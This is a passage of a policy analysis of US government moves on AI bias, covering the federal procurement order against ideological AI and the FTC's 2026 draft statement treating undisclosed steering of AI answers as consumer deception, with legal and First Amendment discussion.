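The order's ban on built-in judgments exempts those that users can easily see. The ban would therefore allow a developer to instruct its model to favour one party's tax policy, provided it published the instruction where every user can read it. Trump also directed OMB to let vendors show transparency by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. These provisions protect users' right to know about steering, not a right to neutral answers. But the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", with no exception for disclosure. One agency could therefore accept the tax model because its instruction is public, while another rejects it as partisan.

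The ban also covers only judgments that developers build in on purpose, so a model can pick up a political lean from its training text without violating the ban. Truth-seeking may not remove that lean either, since Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained for truthfulness leaned left.

The list of DEI concepts is harder to reconcile with neutrality. It includes distorting facts about race, which few people would defend, but also unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and people disagree about how much they explain. If an official asks why home ownership differs between racial groups, an even-handed answer would include systemic racism among the possible causes and give the evidence for and against it. A vendor worried about "incorporation" of the concept might leave it out, which would favour those who reject that explanation. The order names no comparable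 ideas from the political right, so it doesn't treat the two sides equally.

A defender could reply that DEI is only an example, chosen because of actual failures. The later documents partly support this, since OMB dropped the example and GSA's June draft referred to dogma in general. But the order still contains the list, and it has no other definition of "ideological" for officials to apply.

### A buyer's choice or pressure on everyone's chatbot

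The government argues that it is acting as a customer. In the order, Trump accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but argues that it must not buy models that put ideology ahead of the truth. Any large buyer can specify what it wants. A tax office that needs a chatbot to explain tax law has good reason not to want the chatbot's opinion on whether taxes are too high. A company that rejects the terms loses the government's business but can still sell to the public, whereas a company that rejects China's rules cannot sell to the public there. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal on hidden steering, by contrast, is not limited to what the government buys.

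Critics reply that vendors may retune the product that everyone uses. Training and maintaining two versions of a model costs more than one, so a developer might change its main model to satisfy the government. The public would then get answers tuned to the government's approval, although no law required it. Trump's remarks at the signing make this concern more credible. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism" in technology. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even GSA's final wording leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though much less than the drafts did.

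A cheaper option for vendors is to give government users a different system prompt, much as xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without its public instructions. GSA's March draft provided for testing the system as configured for government users, and OMB's memo mentions customisable instructions as a control that agencies can ask about. But such instructions correct unequal standards less reliably than they correct missing viewpoints, so a vendor whose model treated matching requests unequally might still have to retrain it. GSA's current clause calls for reasonable efforts in training as well as configuration.

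Vague tests increase the pressure to retune models, because a company that doesn't know what officials will count as "ideological content" has a reason to avoid anything they might dislike. GSA has a reason to keep its exact test questions secret, since vendors could train their models to pass them. But it could still publish its definition of ideological content, with examples from both left and right.

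## The US proposal to treat hidden steering as consumer deception

A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the government's contract terms, but it still has to obey the law against deceiving customers. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to use that law against AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. The nine-page draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is about Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until 31 July.

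The draft statement responds to Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, in which President Trump directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The draft therefore concerns state law as well as users. The order also provides for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

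A policy statement tells companies how the FTC reads existing law and what kind of case it might bring, but it creates no new duties. It is the agency's least binding form of guidance, and the agency doesn't normally ask for comments on a draft, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) points out. Users can't sue under Section 5 themselves, so any protection depends on the FTC choosing to act.

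### A promise, an expectation and a reason to care

The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since the 1980s. It has to show that a company said, left out or did something, that this was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and that it was *material*, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions about the product. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, explains that the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

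For the first part, the Commission relies mainly on the companies' advertising. It argues that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Its examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

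The Commission infers from these promises that reasonable consumers expect an AI system to try to give truthful and accurate answers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes its conclusion that companies which steer outputs toward "unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive consumers unless they disclose the steering. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the Commission accepts that systems also aim for brevity, clarity and relevance, and that users sometimes want fiction. The Commission also exempts cybersecurity limits that companies impose, and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect.

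The Commission's main example of forbidden steering is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the company considers "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists two others: changing answers because of political or public pressure and changing them to avoid liability under state law.

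The Commission says steering matters to consumers because they use AI for medical, financial and personal questions and, it claims, accept AI outputs without checking them over 90% of the time. The most detailed response to the draft, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), traces this figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The column's headline is that 91% of users do not fact-check AI, which is a share of people rather than of answers, and the two can differ a good deal. Either figure suggests that people rely on AI, but not that they would choose another product if they knew about the steering.

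The Commission presumes that consumers would care. Its own 1983 guidelines allow this presumption for express claims and for claims about central features such as performance or safety, but call for "special caution" with other implied claims. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the Commission could probably prove materiality but should have to do so in each case.

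The test fits Grok's temporary refusal to name Elon Musk as a source of misinformation better than it fits the Commission's hypothetical example. A user who had read that Grok was truth-seeking would not have expected the refusal, and would probably have cared. A political lean that comes from raters' slight preferences is harder to classify, because the draft is aimed at deliberate steering, and the developer chose to train on ratings but may not have wanted or noticed the lean.

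### Why the draft excuses hallucinations

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model produces because of its technical limits, such as an invented court case. The Commission mostly excuses hallucinations because companies promise only to try to be accurate. A company whose model gets a date wrong by mistake may still have kept its promise to aim for the best answer, but it has broken that promise if it trained the model to give the wrong date.

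Even under the exception, a company that misstates how often its model hallucinates can deceive people, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). Sayyed supports the exception and wants the Commission to extend it to ordinary safety training and refusals that follow a published policy.

The company's motive for steering makes no difference under the draft. A developer that distorts an answer to protect a minority, calm a politician or comply with a state law is as liable as one that does it for money. The same rule is settled in deception law generally, because a seller's good intentions don't prevent the customer from being misled.

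The company can avoid liability by disclosing the steering to consumers. The Commission requires the disclosure to make clear that the company is putting other objectives ahead of those consumers asked for or would expect, according to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *FTC* (2026). A line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the steering departs from expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

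A vegan charity that labels every answer as advocacy would easily comply with the proposal. xAI probably couldn't rely on having posted Grok's prompts on a site for programmers, since few Grok users would see them there. Companies between these two cases would have to guess whether their disclosures were enough. Arnold & Porter asks whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough, which is unclear from the draft.

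### Slants that nobody chose

The draft would give legal backing to the right to know about steering, but not to a right to be free of inherited bias. Under this theory, the shortage of women in Google's 2013 pictures of chief executives would not have been deceptive if it came from the web, but it might have been deceptive for Google to quietly raise their share to 50%.

This difference is defensible. Deception law covers gaps between what a company says and what it does, and a developer can disclose an instruction it wrote but not every association its model learned from billions of pages. A regulator that policed all inherited bias would also have to set a correct baseline for every subject, which would give it far more power over answers than the draft does.

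This defence works for slants the company doesn't know about, but not for those it does. If a company's own tests show that its hiring software underrates women, and it keeps advertising the software as accurate, it misleads employers as much as if an engineer had added the bias on purpose. The draft treats the company's motive as irrelevant, so the origin of a known fault seems irrelevant too. And if the company knows how to remove a slant, that slant isn't a technical limit.

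The FTC has already applied this reasoning. In January 2025 it issued an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. The FTC didn't need to show that anyone had built the bias in, because its case was about the advertising claim. It would be more consistent to require companies to disclose any serious slant they know about, whether inherited or chosen, when their advertising leads people to expect otherwise.

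The draft could also discourage companies from correcting bias. A company that leaves an inherited bias alone takes little risk under the theory, but one that corrects it may have to display a prominent notice or face an investigation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, objects that the Commission focuses on hypothetical deception and ignores documented bias in software for housing, credit and employment. It argues that this bias arises where protections are missing, not because of them.

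### A corrected hiring tool

What a correction does matters a great deal in hiring software. The ACLU (2026), the civil liberties organisation, cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted more men than women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. It also cites a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women.

Imagine a similar tool that picks 50 people for interview from 100 men and 100 women. It learned from an employer's past hiring and picks 35 men and 15 women. Without telling the employer, the developer adjusts it to pick 25 of each. The table shows how many of its choices must be wrong, meaning not among the 50 best applicants.

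| The 50 best applicants | Wrong choices before the change | Wrong choices after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 men and 25 women | At least 10 | Possibly none |
| 35 men and 15 women | Possibly none | At least 10 |

The developer made the same change in both rows, but the change could remove errors in the first row and must add some in the second. The developer may not know which row describes its situation, because employers see only how the people they hired turned out.

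The employer wants the best applicants. In the second row, the developer has replaced that aim with another without saying so, and the FTC's proposal would treat the change as deceptive. By the same logic, the FTC should not object in the first row, where the change serves the employer's aim. But its discussion of state law treats efforts to avoid unequal outcomes mainly as a source of distortion, so a cautious developer might not want to rely on the difference between the two rows. Arnold & Porter adds that a disclosure may also have to reach the people a company uses a system on, in this case the applicants.

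Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, placed broad duties on companies to avoid discriminatory outcomes. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, a lighter law that focuses on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It would mainly address whether applicants know about the automated decision and can use their rights, not whether the tool picks 15 women or 25. However, the FTC reads one section as making developers potentially liable when customers' use of their products leads to discrimination, which would make the correction a precaution against a lawsuit.

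Civil rights groups would call the change a repair. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gives the example of a tenant-screening system that accepts white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants, and finds it "bizarre" to describe fixing that system as deception. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law group NCLC, rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

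The civil rights groups are right about the first row. In the second row, the correction does make the tool less accurate by the employer's measure. The groups could still reply that this measure is unfair, for example if "best" means the applicants whom past managers would have rated highest. This is the baseline problem again, and referring to accuracy, as the FTC's draft does, doesn't solve it.

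The developer could also avoid most of the dispute by telling the employer what it changed and why. Sayyed uses this point against the Commission's argument that Section 5 overrides a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. A company can obey both laws by adjusting its tool to suit Colorado and disclosing the adjustment to suit the FTC. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, had already argued in a March letter that nothing in the wording of Section 5 overrides state law.

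The Commission's best answer is that state liability leads developers to make many small changes that are hard to describe to users, and so interferes with the federal law. That is possible, but the Commission would need evidence. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points out that the draft cites no documented case of a company deceiving a consumer by trying to follow a state AI law. No court has ruled on the Commission's theory. xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which the Justice Department joined in April 2026, is based on the Constitution instead.

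### Evidence, vagueness and the judge of truth

One argument for the proposal is that users usually can't detect steering from the answer alone, so competition doesn't punish companies for it. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it has unexpected aims, and supports the Commission's strict view of fine print. State Attorneys General (2026) are wary of losing their own powers but agree that consumers rely on what AI companies say in public. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FDD, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, though it finds the proposal incomplete.

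But the Commission offers little evidence of what consumers expect, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). The draft cites no surveys, complaints, or studies of what consumers understand, although the FTC requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. The groups add that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, so consumers can already see that companies build their systems with different aims.

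Sayyed regards some of the quoted slogans, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", as *puffery*, vague boasting that the law doesn't treat as a factual promise. People who accept answers unchecked may also expect a system that balances accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The ACLU cites a survey in which 91% of British adults thought AI systems should treat people fairly, and argues that consumers may well expect AI companies to obey discrimination law. The survey measured what people think AI systems should do, which isn't quite the same as what they expect, but the Commission has no better figure to support its position.

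The Commission could have found some evidence for its view of consumers. Research described earlier suggests that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources, and that a fair number dislike being steered. These findings support that view better than advertising slogans do, but they don't show what Americans expect of a particular product, which a court would want to know. Sayyed suggests that before the FTC finishes the statement, it use its power to demand information from companies.

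There is also little evidence that companies steer their systems this way. According to Sayyed, the central claim is based on a single news report about remarks by an Anthropic employee. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found that all but one of the draft's examples were hypothetical. The exception was a company that exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff, which is ordinary false advertising.

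Critics also object that nobody can tell what the draft forbids. The Commission concedes in a footnote that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says the draft gives no standard for deciding when an objective is "unexpected". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses a disease from labelled examples, but not for a language model's behaviour as a whole. A model needs post-training before it is very useful, so there is no unsteered version to compare it with.

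That argument counts against judging whole models, but single answers can still be accurate or inaccurate. Sayyed would therefore limit the policy to things the FTC can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it claimed to. This would make the policy much clearer, but it would leave out many of the answers people complain about. For example, a chatbot that secretly favoured a meat rule could make only true statements about emissions and never mention farmers.

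The draft's examples of hidden aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", with no comparable example from the right. The Commission could easily show that it means to be even-handed by adding one such as Grok's instruction to protect Musk. Sayyed objects that the Commission exempts some safety measures without explaining why users would expect those and not others. A safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for, though they can see a refusal and may not notice a slanted answer.

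The broadest objection is that a government agency would become the judge of truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with the FTC announcing that newspapers promise the truth and then requiring any with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They warn that a future Commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* cites as a precedent the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its choice of news might deceive users.

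The FTC could avoid much of this danger by looking at a company's conduct instead of its model's answers. If internal documents showed that a company told its model to play down a subject while advertising that it didn't, the FTC could prove deception without deciding what is true about that subject. Phillips-Brown similarly proposes judging search engines by their own stated aims. But a statement about the "suppression of accuracy" encourages officials to start from answers they think are wrong.

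### Moody v. NetChoice and whether AI output is speech

The constitutional objection relies mostly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers biased.

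The ACLU argues that developers make the same kind of choice. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, models should avoid erotica and gore and use reliable sources, much as platforms set rules for posts. The ACLU distinguishes these choices from using AI to decide who gets a job or a flat, which governments may regulate as conduct. It would therefore let the government act against a biased hiring tool but not against a chatbot's politics, while the FTC's draft casts doubt on laws against biased hiring tools and would police chatbots' politics.

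*Moody* doesn't settle the matter for AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with free speech rights has made the choice when a company leaves it to a language model. The Court also declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. A model trained only to earn thumbs-up ratings resembles such a feed, whereas a company that writes political instructions for its model behaves more like an editor. The deliberate steering that troubles the FTC may therefore have the strongest claim to free speech protection. A New York court accepted such a claim when it dismissed the case over Baidu's search results.

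Lower courts have reached different conclusions. The ACLU cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which federal courts in California and Hawaii held that the First Amendment protects AI-generated political speech. But in those cases, people used AI to make their own political points, so there was an obvious human speaker.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model should count. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later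 agreed to settle, before a higher court had ruled on the question.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to respond to First Amendment objections by saying that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the amendment does not protect. A newspaper has a right to publish slanted editorials but not to lie to advertisers about how many copies it sells. Likewise, a developer that falsely says it gives its chatbot no political instructions would have a weak free speech defence. The defence would be much stronger if the only promise were one the FTC had inferred from a slogan, because the agency would then be punishing the slant more than any false statement about it.

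Required disclosures raise a related problem. Courts generally let the government make companies disclose information about their products if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be neither, since the developer might sincerely believe that its corrections make the model more accurate.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts instead. These prompts already exist, so no company would have to declare an ideology. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness of this kind. Such a rule would have exposed the instruction that protected Musk. It would not reveal anything a developer did in post-training, so it would work better with a plain summary of the guidelines used there.

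### Since the comments closed

There is no sign that the FTC had issued a final statement or brought a case on this theory by early December 2026. It doesn't need the final statement to bring a case, because Section 5 already applies to AI companies. But it would have to persuade a judge, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The FTC has meanwhile turned to other questions about AI. Zweifel-Keegan's October column, *A view from DC*, discusses the agency's position that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do. The column also notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took a narrower view of the agency's powers in 2024, when he opposed penalising Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that blaming a developer for what others might do with a general tool could discourage innovation.

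The draft may affect companies even if the FTC never enforces it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears that companies will do less to comply with civil rights law because compliance now looks risky. The developer of the hiring tool has until January 2027, when Colorado's new law takes effect, to decide what to do. It can reduce its risk under both that law and the FTC's theory by testing whether the correction improves the choice of applicants and by telling employers and applicants what it changed.
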